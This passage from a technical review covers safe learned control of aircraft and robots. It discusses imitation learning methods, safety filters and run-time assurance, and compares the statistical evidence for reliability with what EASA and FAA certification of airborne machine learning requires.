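*An Integrated Imitation and Reinforcement Learning Methodology for Robust Agile Aircraft Control* applies this approach to two aerobatic manoeuvres, the split-S and the chandelle. In a split-S, the aircraft rolls upside down and pulls through a half-loop, ending lower and flying in the opposite direction. A chandelle is a climbing turn of 180 degrees.

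The pilot recordings came from an aircraft designed by Turkish Aerospace Industries, and there were too few for training. The researchers therefore extracted the roll, pitch and yaw rates and used a conventional controller to reproduce them in a simulated F-16 at a range of speeds and altitudes. The 56 simulations produced 39,480 training samples. The conventional controller also served as the expert for DAgger because it can supply a command for any state.

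The cloned network drifted away from the intended manoeuvres. The researchers then used a variant of DAgger in which the network flies as long as its rotation rates stay within a tolerance of the pilot's, and the controller takes over when they don't. The table shows the typical (root mean square) error in rotation rate, in degrees per second, converted from the published squared errors.

| Training | Split-S | Chandelle |
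|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 22 | 7 |
| One round of the DAgger variant | 7 | 8 |
| Two rounds | 6 | 4 |

The first round made the chandelle slightly worse, possibly because, according to the published algorithm, the new training data include the network's own commands whenever it is within the tolerance. The original DAgger always records the expert's command, so the network never trains on its own errors.

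The researchers transferred the network to the Turkish aircraft by retraining about a tenth of its parameters on a single pilot demonstration. After retraining, the errors were 4 degrees per second for the split-S and 9 for the chandelle. These tests used the same speed and altitude as the demonstration, so they are weak evidence of how the network would perform in other conditions.

When the researchers made the simulated aircraft heavier, the network began both manoeuvres smoothly but could not complete them. They added a second network that makes small corrections to the first one's commands. They trained it by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a reward, and rewarded it for keeping the rotation rates close to the pilot's. After one to two hours of training, the heavier aircraft completed both manoeuvres.

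All of these tests were simulations, and they measured how closely the controllers matched a pilot rather than how much safety margin they kept. An error of 6 degrees per second held in one direction for ten seconds would leave the aircraft 60 degrees from its intended attitude. In a split-S near the ground, a much smaller error could take the aircraft below its minimum altitude.

### Pushing the expert towards danger

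Ciftci, Chiu and colleagues (2024), in *SAFE-GIL*, record recoveries without letting a half-trained network take control. They first compute the value function V, the best achievable margin in Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. In this calculation, they treat the future network's errors as a disturbance that adds to the control input. During data collection, they repeat four steps:

1. The expert chooses a command for the current state.
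2. A computer draws a random limit for the disturbance, between zero and a chosen maximum.
3. Within that limit, it selects the disturbance that lowers V fastest, which pushes the system towards the forbidden states.
4. It applies the command plus the disturbance, but records only the expert's command.

Suppose a pilot commands a right turn of 10 degrees per second to avoid a mast, and the computer subtracts 4 degrees per second. The drone turns at only 6 degrees per second and gets closer to the mast than the pilot intended. The recording pairs the drone's original state with the pilot's command of 10 degrees per second, and it also includes the sharper turn that the pilot then needs. A network trained on these data has examples of how to recover from mistakes that the pilot would not normally make.

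The random limit keeps the computer from always pushing at full strength, which could take the system into states from which even the expert cannot recover.

Ciftci and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated wheeled robot that drives among obstacles at 1 metre per second. The expert was a model predictive controller. For each disturbance setting, they trained ten networks and ran each from 100 random starting states. The collision rate was 19% when the maximum disturbance was 20% of the steering range, 11% when it was 40%, and 7% when it was 60%. Driving became slightly less efficient, with the control cost of the safe runs rising by 6% between the lowest and highest settings.

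Ordinary behaviour cloning led to many more collisions than training with the directed disturbance, especially with few demonstrations. Three methods that add random noise to the expert's commands did not make the robot safer, so the direction of the disturbance matters. Adding the directed disturbance to DAgger also reduced collisions.

The aircraft test simulated the camera-based taxiing task that Lin and colleagues also studied. The expert was a simple controller with access to the exact position. Each setting had five networks and 16 random starting states.

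| Maximum disturbance (share of steering range) | Runs that left the runway | Typical distance from centreline in safe runs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 66% | 3.1 m |
| 30% | 63% | 3.5 m |
| 50% | 11% | 3.8 m |

Ciftci and colleagues recommend disturbances of 20% to 30% as the best compromise between safety and performance. In the taxiing test, most runs still ended off the runway at 30%, so an engineer would have to find the right level separately for each system. Even the lowest failure rate, one run in nine, is far too high for an aircraft in service.

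The third test used a real Crazyflie 2.1, a quadrotor small enough to fit in a hand. A person flew it with a game controller to give five demonstrations in two obstacle layouts. The researchers then flew each trained network five times in each of four layouts, two of which were new. The ordinary cloned network collided in 11 of 20 flights, and the SAFE-GIL network in none.

A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. But by the hold-out formula, 20 flights without a collision show with 95% confidence only that the collision probability is below 14%, and only for these four layouts.

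### Checking each plan before the robot moves

Jung, Anthony and colleagues (2024), in *RAIL*, leave the trained network as it is and check its output. Their networks produce a plan of 32 commands, and the robot executes the first 8 or 16 before it needs a new plan. The robot also keeps a backup manoeuvre in memory that brings it to a safe stop. For each new plan, the filter does the following:

1. It computes an outer approximation of the space that the robot sweeps through during the part of the plan to be executed.
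2. If this space is free of obstacles, it searches for a new backup manoeuvre that starts where that part ends.
3. If it finds one, the robot executes the part and stores the new backup.
4. If either check fails, the robot executes the old backup.

Every part that the robot executes therefore ends in a state from which it has a known way to stop. If the robot starts with a valid backup, it will always have one, however bad the network's plans are.

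This argument depends on the outer approximation. For a robot arm, Jung and colleagues use each joint's speed and a maximum acceleration to calculate how far the joint can move between two commands. They take that maximum from the demonstrations and add a small margin. If the arm exceeds this limit in use, the computed space may be too small and the guarantee no longer holds.

They tested the filter on a simulated point-like robot in two mazes, with 100 runs for each of three trained networks. They also tested it on a simulated arm that picks up a can among other objects, with 50 runs for each of five trained networks. The arm used either a diffusion policy, which generates commands by gradually removing noise from random numbers, or ACT, a transformer that outputs action chunks. A run counts as a safe success if the robot completes the task without violating any constraint.

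| Task | Success without filter | Safe success without filter | Safe success with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 100% | 15% | 97% |
| Large maze | 100% | 15% | 95% |
| Arm with diffusion policy | 78% | 58% | 68% |
| Arm with ACT | 74% | 62% | 58% |

The filter greatly improved the maze results, partly because the researchers had deliberately made the task hard for the unfiltered network by using demonstrations that included collisions with the walls. The filter still needed the network, because the backup planner alone reached the goal safely in only 58% of runs in the medium maze and 49% in the large one.

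On the arm, the unfiltered networks often succeeded by pushing other objects aside, which violated the constraints. The filter prevented this, and the networks did not always find another way. Runs with the diffusion policy also took nearly twice as long because the filter repeatedly rejected the network's plans.

Jung and colleagues then compared eight versions of each type of network. The filter changed the rate of safe success by between −18 and +16 percentage points, depending on the version. Some of the highest-scoring networks had scored well because of frequent violations, and these lost the most, while some weaker networks improved. Networks that executed 8 commands before replanning did better with the filter than those that executed 16.

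An engineer who picks a network by its success rate and then adds a filter may therefore pick the wrong network. A drone controller could score well in tests by flying closer to other aircraft than the required separation allows. With a filter in place, a slower controller that respects the separation might reach its destination more often.

The researchers also ran the filter on a real robot arm with stationary obstacles, where each plan took about 0.42 seconds to compute. They report that it completed the task safely but give no success rate. A drone flying at 20 metres per second would cover more than 8 metres in that time, so it would need a faster filter or longer plans.

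### What a filter costs and how to reduce it

A filter can itself create a distribution shift, because its interventions take the system to states missing from the demonstrations. In the taxiing test by Ciftci and colleagues, a filter given the aircraft's exact position kept the cloned network on the runway, but the aircraft did not return to the centreline. Their filtered quadrotor swung from one side of the test area to the other, because the network could not resume its task after the filter intervened.

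*From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) reduces this problem for robot arms with a filter that can slow or stop the arm but always keeps it on the network's intended path. The filter computes the space that the arm and a nearby person could occupy, and brakes the arm if they could collide too hard. Because the network receives camera images and joint angles but no speeds, its inputs during slow motion along the path are much like those in the demonstrations.

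In simulation, with 100 runs on each of three tasks, the average success rate was 70% with the braking filter off and 69% with it on. A filter based on a control barrier function, which pushes the arm away from danger, reduced success to 4%. Even with the braking filter off, the system converted the network's commands into smooth joint movements. With the original controller and no conversion, the network succeeded in 91% of runs. The complete system's success rate was therefore 22 percentage points lower, and braking accounted for only about one of those points.

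Römer and colleagues ran four combinations of task and network 30 times each on a real arm. Average success was 79% without the filter and 80% with it. Every run without the filter included moments when the arm could have hit the person too hard, but no run with the filter did. The filter's safety guarantee requires known limits on the person's speed and acceleration, measurement errors, and how far the arm deviates from its commands.

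Braking along the path is less useful for aircraft. A stopped arm counts as safe even if the person then touches it, but a drone hovering in the path of a departing airliner is in danger. For a fixed-wing aircraft, the backup manoeuvre would have to end where the aircraft can keep flying, such as in a holding circle outside every other aircraft's reachable set.

A filter can also raise the success rate by keeping the system in states like those the network was trained on. Ahmed, Akash and Begum (2026), in *To Do or Not to Do*, do this for robot arms controlled from camera images. Their safe set contains the arm positions from which the camera can see the target and the image resembles those in the demonstrations. To find these positions, they generate artificial images from many viewpoints near the demonstrated ones and run them through the network's vision layers. Near the edge of the set,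 a recovery controller changes the command just enough to keep the arm inside.

A real robot arm's success rate at sorting sweets rose from about 60% to 87% with one network and from 70% to 85% with another. When the researchers disturbed the arm and added unfamiliar objects, the second network succeeded in 45% of runs without the recovery controller and 83% with it.

Ahmed and colleagues' "execution guarantee" covers completing the task but not avoiding collisions, and it assumes that a clear path to the target exists. The inequality in the published condition for the recovery controller is reversed, presumably by a misprint. As printed, it would move the arm out of the safe set at the set's edge, which contradicts the paper's own definition.

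*TAIL-Safe* (2026) takes a similar approach. It uses a learned score for each combination of state and command, and a filter that guides the robot back to states with high scores. *FAITH* (2026) trains a controller by reinforcement learning with the filter already active, so the controller adapts to the filter's interventions. An engineer could apply a similar method to imitation learning by running DAgger with the filter active, which would add the states that follow an intervention to the training data.

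Another option is to use safety information only during training. Cao, Joa and Borrelli (2025), in *A Simple Approach to Constraint-Aware Imitation Learning with Application to Autonomous Racing*, train a simulated racing car to minimise

‖π(y) − π*(x)‖² − λ log p(x⁺),

where y is what the car's sensors measure, x⁺ is the predicted next state, p is the estimated probability that this state is safe, and λ sets the weight of the safety term. Two steering errors of the same size now have different penalties if one leads towards the wall and the other away from it.

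To estimate p, Cao and colleagues label every state from a successful run as safe. They label states from failed runs as unsafe unless those states lie in the convex hull of nearby safe states. They use only nearby states because the hull of all the safe states could extend across the wall on the inside of a bend.

With camera images as input, the car completed 50 laps in a row, while a network trained by DAgger without the safety term never completed more than 10. The safer car took 18% longer per lap than the expert. The 50-lap result probably overstates its reliability, because every test began from the same state and the researchers stopped training when the test results peaked. The method has no formal guarantee, since both p and the prediction of the next state are learned.

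### When the model is wrong

Filtering can give a guarantee that holds for any network, but only if the model, disturbance limits, state estimate and obstacle positions are correct. Changing the training data gives no guarantee even with a perfect model, because the network can still make a larger error than any in the demonstrations.

The quadrotor experiment by Ciftci and colleagues is a rare test of both approaches with the same faulty model. In the model, the drone adopts a new roll or pitch angle immediately, whereas the real drone responds with a delay. With a filter based on this model, the cloned network had no collisions in the easiest layout but collided in 40% of flights in a harder one. When the researchers simulated the same intervention without the delay, the drone avoided the obstacle. The SAFE-GIL network had no collisions in either layout, although its training used the same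 model.

The difference lies in how accurate a model each method needs. SAFE-GIL uses the model only to choose a direction to push the drone, so a rough one is enough. The recorded corrections come from a person flying the real drone, so they already account for the delay. The filter, however, needs the model to give the exact boundary of the safe set.

In the earlier example, a drone flying at a wall at 20 metres per second needs 40 metres to stop. Suppose a filter commands braking at exactly that distance, but the brakes respond 0.2 seconds late. The drone covers 4 metres before it begins to slow, and hits the wall at about 6 metres per second. An engineer who knows the delay can prevent this by adding 4 metres to the margin.

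Errors in the state estimate are harder to correct. In the taxiing test, the filter used the exact position, but a real aircraft would have to estimate its position from the camera. With an estimator trained only on images from the demonstrations, the filter made almost no difference. Training the estimator on 10,000 images from all over the runway helped only slightly, because the filter still intervened too rarely and too late. The SAFE-GIL network needed no position estimate once it was trained.

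Adding a filter with exact position data to the SAFE-GIL network reduced taxiing failures further, with little loss of performance, because the network could continue after the filter intervened. An engineer can then test the complete system with the hold-out method. The quadrotor experiment had 20 test flights, but showing with 95% confidence that the collision probability is below 1% would take 299 independent flights without a collision, with the same sensors, delays and kinds of obstacle as in service.

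## Flight experience and the evidence aviation authorities require

A drone that shares airspace with airliners needs a collision rate far below one in 100 flights. Learned controllers have flown full-size fighter aircraft, but with a safety pilot on board who could take over. These flights show what the controllers can do but are little help in estimating how often they would fail, so aviation authorities ask for other kinds of evidence.

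### A checked system around an unchecked one

Run-time assurance lets an aircraft use a controller that nobody has fully verified. A monitor watches this primary controller, and a simpler recovery controller takes over when waiting longer would be unsafe. To show that the aircraft is safe, engineers have to verify only the monitor, the recovery controller and the switch between them. The safety filters in the previous section work on the same principle.

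Suppose a network controls the descending drone from the section on proofs, which can reduce its descent rate by 2 metres per second every second. The drone is 20 metres above its minimum altitude and descending at 6 metres per second, so it needs 12 metres to level off. The monitor calculates that one more second at this rate would leave the drone 14 metres above the minimum, which is enough room to level off, so the network keeps control. A second later, the same calculation gives 8 metres, which is less than the 12 it needs. The recovery controller takes over at 14 metres and levels the drone off 2 metres above the minimum.

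As with those filters, the protection is only as good as the braking model and the measured altitude.

### Automatic recovery in the F-16

The best-known example in service is the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system, which the US Air Force introduced in 2014. The pilot is the unchecked primary controller. The system, which has no learned component, continuously predicts the path of an automatic recovery and compares it with a digital terrain map. If that path is about to touch the terrain, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up at about 5 g and then returns control to the pilot.

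The system's designers put doing no harm first, not interfering with the pilot second, and preventing collisions third. Pilots would switch off a system that interrupted ordinary low flying, so this one intervenes very late.

In 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn, and the system pulled the aircraft out of its dive. By early 2019, the programme had credited the system with saving seven F-16s and eight pilots, and later counts are higher. This is strong evidence that automatic recovery works in real emergencies, but it does not give a failure rate. Even seven successes in seven independent emergencies would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure probability of up to 35%. A list of saves also leaves out failures, so an engineer estimating reliability would need to add every crash in which the system should have intervened and every needless intervention.

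Terrain is also a much easier obstacle than another aircraft. It stays still, and a map shows where it is, so the F-16 system doesn't need to predict a reachable set for it.

### Learned agents in fighter aircraft

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test experimental flight software. In December 2022, a learned agent flew it for more than 17 hours in a first series of tests. Learned agents then flew dogfights against a crewed F-16 in September 2023, in a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. The two aircraft came within about 2,000 feet of each other. Safety pilots on board could disconnect the agent at any time, and DARPA reported that they never had to during the dogfights.

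In May and June 2025, the Swedish manufacturer Saab and the German company Helsing flew an agent called Centaur on a Gripen E fighter. It made three flights, all with a pilot on board, and flew the last one against a real aircraft.

According to public accounts, the agents in both programmes were trained by reinforcement learning, mainly in simulators, rather than by imitating pilots. Their flights are therefore poor evidence for behaviour cloning. None of the cloned controllers in the previous section flew a real aircraft larger than a hand-sized quadrotor.

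The X-62A teams also changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights. Such frequent changes are useful for development, but a statistical test requires the system to stay the same. Flights before and after a major change test different controllers, so an engineer can't simply add their hours together.

A safety pilot is also an imperfect safeguard. Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues warn in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017) that handing control back to a pilot is a common cause of accidents.

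An automatic supervisor replaced the safety pilot in a test on a quadrotor that was learning, by reinforcement learning, to follow a vertical path close to the ground. The quadrotor started with a poor controller. The supervisor used a safe set from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, computed with a model that treats the aircraft as a point mass. It also continuously estimated the forces that the model leaves out.

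The supervisor usually overrides the learning controller because the quadrotor has reached the edge of the safe set. It also does so when new measurements no longer match the estimated forces, because the safe set itself may then be wrong.

For the second situation, Fisac and colleagues prove how long the limits on the disturbance remain valid after a check. If the actual disturbance is inside its limits by a margin m, they stay valid for at least

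Δt = m / ((L₁ + L₂)C).

Here L₁ is how fast the disturbance can change as the state changes, L₂ is how fast the limits can change, and C is the fastest the state can change. In a simplified case with m = 0.5, L₁ + L₂ = 1 and C = 1, the limits hold for at least half a second.

After the quadrotor had learned its task without crashing, the researchers switched on a fan that it had never encountered. The quadrotor retreated from the disturbed air when the second check was active. Without that check, the fan could drive the quadrotor into the ground even though the supervisor was applying its safe control rule.

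The formula is valid only if the disturbance depends on the state alone and changes smoothly with it, so it does not cover the moment when someone switches on the fan. The supervisor can react only once the measurements change. It reacted soon enough in this experiment, but a stronger gust closer to the ground might leave it too little time.

### How many flight hours a proof would take

For large airliners, authorities expect a catastrophic failure to have a probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. Suppose such failures occur at a constant rate λ. The probability of T hours without one is e^(−λT). To show with 95% confidence that λ is below 10⁻⁹, an engineer needs

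e^(−10⁻⁹ T) ≤ 0.05, so T ≥ ln(20) × 10⁹ ≈ 3 × 10⁹ hours.

A thousand aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take a thousand years to fly the required 3 billion hours. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion, and a new version of the software would restart the count.

By the same formula, 17 hours without a dangerous failure show only that such failures occur less than once every 5.7 hours on average. The X-62A tests were not meant to establish a failure rate.

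Run-time assurance may lower the reliability that the network itself must demonstrate, but the assurance system's own reliability is still hard to demonstrate by testing. Suppose a network gives a dangerous command once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor or recovery controller fails in one case out of a million. If the two kinds of failure are independent, they coincide once in a billion hours. Demonstrating the one-in-a-million failure rate by testing alone would take about three million interventions without a failure.

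The weakest part of the safety case is the assumption that the network and its monitor fail independently. Suppose the network issues a dangerous command once every 1,000 hours, and one in 1,000 of those commands results from a wrong estimate of another aircraft's position. If the monitor uses the same estimate, both fail together once in a million hours, a thousand times the permitted rate of once in a billion. Giving the monitor its own sensor would reduce this risk more than improving the network would.

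Authorities require developers of conventional software to trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it and to test that code, with more rigour where an error would be more dangerous. They have never relied on billions of test hours for such software. A trained network has no line of code that corresponds to a requirement such as "keep five miles from other aircraft". Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer (2025) explain in *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that its behaviour comes from its data. Authorities therefore need a different way to judge how developers built the network.

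### The documents and what they cover

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published the most detailed requirements, in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning. Its approach, called learning assurance, requires developers to define the operating conditions, control the quality of the data, estimate how well the network will perform on new cases, and monitor it in service. The paper is guidance for early projects and is not binding.

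In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) listed the documents that followed, including a formal proposal for rules, NPA 2025-07, and a draft of Issue 03. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

Since 2019, the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have worked on a joint industry standard, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. In August 2025, they expected to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now gives a target of 31 December 2026.

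The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in 2024. It contains principles and plans rather than detailed requirements. The FAA favours introducing AI gradually, starting with lower-risk uses, and treats systems that stay fixed after training separately from those that continue to learn in service.

| Document | Status in December 2026 | Scope |
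|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Published March 2024, guidance | Supervised and unsupervised learning, Levels 1 and 2 |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 03 | Draft of June 2026, comments closed in August | Adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Proposed in November 2025 | Supervised and unsupervised learning, Levels 1 and 2 |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft | Machine learning, with a separate study of reinforcement learning due in June 2027 |
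| FAA roadmap | Published 2024 | General principles |

EASA's levels describe how much authority the system has. At Level 1 it assists a person, and at Level 2 it can act while a person oversees it and can override it. At Level 3 it has full authority, with either remote human monitoring or none. A drone that reroutes itself around departing aircraft with nobody watching is at Level 3. The draft of Issue 03 is the only EASA document that covers this level, and EASA (2026) described the draft on its release as an exploration of such uses.

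EASA also restricts machine learning according to the risk of the function. Aviation engineers assign each piece of software a level from A, where an error could contribute to a catastrophe, down to D, where the effect is minor. Under Issue 02, EASA initially accepts supervised learning only at C and below, and unsupervised learning only at D. If a drone relies entirely on a network's polygons to stay clear of airliners, an error in one polygon could cause a mid-air collision, so the network would probably be at level A, which EASA does not yet accept.

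A run-time monitor may not solve this problem. In conventional design, engineers can sometimes lower the level of one component because an independent one backs it up. EASA rules this out for items inside the machine learning part of a system. Read literally, this means even a perfect safety filter would not bring a level A network down to level C. EASA does recommend monitors with a conventional backup, but only to protect against the risk that remains when developers can't fully meet its demands on learning and explanation.

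The rules also favour methods other than those with the most flight experience. Issue 02 covers behaviour cloning because it is supervised learning. DAgger also seems to qualify if engineers run all its rounds before approval and then freeze the network. The agents that flew the X-62A and the Gripen used reinforcement learning, which Issue 02 excludes.

### What a learned reachable set would have to show

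EASA's first technical requirement is a precise description of the conditions in which the polygon network will operate. For the whole aircraft, this description is called the operational domain. The network has its own, more detailed version, called the operational design domain, which lists every relevant parameter with its permitted range, including ranges that depend on each other. For example, a drone might be permitted to fly in winds of up to 15 metres per second while its polygon network is approved only up to 10. Between those speeds, the drone would need another way to avoid traffic.

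*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that EASA gives only limited guidance on how to get from the first description to the second. This step is hard for a system that predicts the movements of other aircraft, because the drone's engineers can choose the drone's operating conditions but not how other pilots fly.

The data must also cover the whole domain. One method EASA suggests is to divide each parameter into ranges and count the data in every combination. If wind speed, wind direction, aircraft type and departure route are each divided into five groups, there are 625 combinations. An earlier section showed that 95% coverage with 95% confidence takes at least 59 departures, so achieving this in every combination would take nearly 37,000 departures, spread evenly. Real traffic is uneven, so rare aircraft in rare winds would still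 have too few.

For the final tests, EASA asks only for coverage of all pairs of parameters. As few as 25 well-chosen combinations out of the 625 include every pair of values, but they can miss a failure that requires three conditions at once, such as a heavy aircraft on a sharply turning route in a strong crosswind.

EASA also wants a limit on how much worse the network may perform in service than in training. It gives a classical formula for the gap G between the two error rates:

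G < √( [d log(2N/d) + log(1/δ)] / N ).

N is the number of independent training examples, δ is the risk that the limit is wrong, and d measures how flexible the network is. For d = 1 million and N = 32 million, the formula allows a gap of up to 36 percentage points. Reducing that limit to one point would take about 124 billion examples.

EASA acknowledges that such limits are often too loose for large networks, and points to limits based on a large, separate test set, which is the idea behind the hold-out method. For a network of any size, about 35,000 fresh samples are enough to show, with 99.9% confidence, that the true error rate is at most one percentage point above the test error rate.

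The polygon network also resembles what EASA calls a surrogate model, a fast approximation of a slower and more accurate calculation. EASA asks developers to document how accurate the slower calculation is and how much uncertainty the approximation adds. EASA allows them to test a surrogate entirely on data from the slower calculation.

That exception would be dangerous here, because the slower polygon search often falls short of the required coverage, and a network that copied its errors perfectly would still pass the test. For certification, an engineer should also test the polygons against recorded positions of real aircraft.

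### Noticing unfamiliar traffic

EASA wants the system to check in service that its inputs stay within the approved range and distribution. Checking a range is simple. If the network is approved for winds of up to 10 metres per second and the drone measures 12, the software can reject the polygon.

A change of distribution is harder to detect because every input may remain within its approved range. For example, an airport could introduce a new departure route without taking any speed, height or wind outside those ranges. However, the drone's operator can record whether each departing aircraft stayed inside its polygon.

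At the 90% level, about 10 out of 100 departing aircraft should leave their polygons. An operator could raise an alarm if 17 or more do. If the departures are independent, the alarm has about a 2% chance of sounding when coverage is still 90%, and about a 98% chance when coverage has fallen to 75%. But the operator learns this only after 100 departures, and drones may have relied on bad polygons in the meantime. Counting these exits helps correct the system for future flights, but each drone still needs a backup.

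EASA asks for enough recorded data to reconstruct the inputs and outputs before and during any unexpected behaviour. For the polygon network, the record should contain the positions it received, the confidence level, the polygon and the aircraft's later path. An investigator needs the path to tell whether the polygon was too small.

### Who vouches for a demonstration

A cloned controller is trained with the expert's commands as the correct answers. EASA makes the applicant, the company seeking approval, responsible for the quality of such answers, even when a supplier provides them. A pilot's licence does not prove that quality, because a skilled pilot can still give a poor command or fly an aircraft whose dynamics differ from those of the aircraft the controller will fly.

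The applicant could check the recorded flights by calculating V, the best achievable margin, along each one. It is better to judge each command than to remove every flight whose state comes too close to the edge of the safe set. Removing those flights would also remove the recoveries that a cloned controller most needs, as the experiments with SAFE-GIL showed. When a pilot in a dangerous position steers back to safety, the recovery is a good example, even though the command that led there is a bad one.

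The test data must be independent of the training data. For safety-related uses, EASA's guidance is that the two sets should share no data points, but that rule alone is too weak for recorded flights. Two moments a tenth of a second apart are different data points but contain almost the same information, so if one is in the training data and the other in the test data, the network can score well by memorizing the flight. Applicants should assign whole flights to one set or the other, and preferably keep some pilots' flights out of the training data entirely.

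Even a fully independent set of expert flights omits the states the network reaches through its own mistakes. EASA also calls for tests of the complete system, with its real computer and sensors, and for operating scenarios in which the system does not perform as expected. Both suit a cloned controller better. The applicant should let the network fly, disturb its flight, and measure the smallest margin in each run.

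Mathematical proofs could supplement these tests. EASA considers them promising for checking robustness but notes that they appear limited to small regions around particular inputs. In *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024) verified some properties of controllers trained by reinforcement learning, but several of the reachability methods they tried produced no useful guarantee.

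### What to check again after retraining

Issue 02 covers only networks that stay fixed after approval, so a drone may not update its network after each departure. Engineers can retrain it on the ground, but they then have to repeat part of the approval work. How much depends on what has changed:

| Change | New data | Checks to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| The same function at another airport | Yes | Operating conditions, training results, tests and performance on new cases |
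| A new function, such as detecting drones as well as aircraft | Yes | All |
| A new version of the training software | No | All checks on training and the finished network |
| A new onboard computer | No | Conversion to the new computer and tests on it |

Moving the polygon network to another runway is a change of the first kind. The engineers can keep its design, but they need departures from the new runway to retrain it. They also have to repeat the conformal calibration, because the old enlargement factor was calculated from the old network's errors on the old routes.

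A test set also becomes less reliable with repeated use. EASA warns that if developers respond to a poor test result by changing the data or the training, they may need a new test set. Otherwise they could keep adjusting the network until it passes by luck. DAgger makes this problem worse because it adds data in every round. Developers can use one set of flights to decide when to stop, but they need a separate set to measure the final result.

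A safety filter makes retraining the network less risky, because the filter's safety proof holds for any network. The filter's thresholds can stay the same if the aircraft, its sensors and the assumed disturbances don't change. Engineers still have to measure how often the filter intervenes, because a new network may fly closer to the edge of the safe set and complete fewer flights.

### From a 95% set to one failure in a billion hours

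A 95% PRS allows another aircraft to leave its predicted region in 5% of cases. This rate is not directly comparable to the limit of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per flight hour, because most aircraft that leave their region do not hit anything.

Taye, Valenti and colleagues (2023), in *Safe and Scalable Real-Time Trajectory Planning Framework for Urban Air Mobility*, keep the two apart in simulations with up to 32 aircraft. Their planner estimates each aircraft's reachable set from a few simulated flights. From these, it learns constants K and γ such that two flights that start a distance r apart are at most

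r K e^(γt)

apart after t seconds. With K = 1 and γ = 0.1 per second, for example, an uncertainty of 10 metres grows to 27 metres in ten seconds. The learned limit has only a probabilistic guarantee, and the simulations include no wind.

The planner receives a penalty for entering another aircraft's reachable set, but Taye and colleagues measure safety by counting near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come dangerously close. An aircraft can enter a reachable set many times without a near mid-air collision, because the other aircraft is usually elsewhere in the set.

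To connect a PRS to a collision rate, suppose a drone always stays outside the predicted regions, with enough separation to allow for the size of both aircraft. A collision then requires the other aircraft to leave its region. The rate is

collisions per hour = n × p × q,

where n is the number of encounters per flight hour, p is the probability that the other aircraft leaves its region during an encounter, and q is the probability of a collision if it does.

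With one encounter per hour and p = 5%, the collision rate stays below 10⁻⁹ per hour only if q is below 2 × 10⁻⁸. If q were one in 1,000, there would be a collision every 20,000 hours on average. Meeting the target with that q would require reducing p to one in a million. Demonstrating this with 95% confidence would take about three million encounters in which the other aircraft never left its region. The resulting regions could also be very large, like the 99.9999% geofence in an earlier section.

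Reducing q is usually better. The drone can leave extra space around each region, update its prediction every second, and carry a separate collision avoidance system. These measures work even when the prediction is wrong, if they don't depend on the same faulty data.

However, q depends on the planner. A shortest-route planner often sends the drone along the edge of a region, where an aircraft that has just left the region would be. If an engineer replaces a large region with a tighter one, the drone flies closer to the traffic, and q may rise even though p stays the same. The engineer therefore can't reuse a value of q measured with a different planner.

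Aircraft also leave their predicted regions for reasons that make a collision more likely. A pilot with an engine failure may turn back towards the runway, into airspace that departing aircraft almost never use and that a planner would treat as free. Most small deviations are harmless, so an average over all deviations could understate the danger of such a turn.

Simulation can estimate q, but showing that q is below 2 × 10⁻⁸ takes about 150 million simulated departures from a region, none leading to a collision. A computer can run that many, but the result is reliable only if the simulated traffic includes engine failures, misunderstood clearances and other rare events at realistic rates. The recordings from a single airport contain no examples of many of these events.
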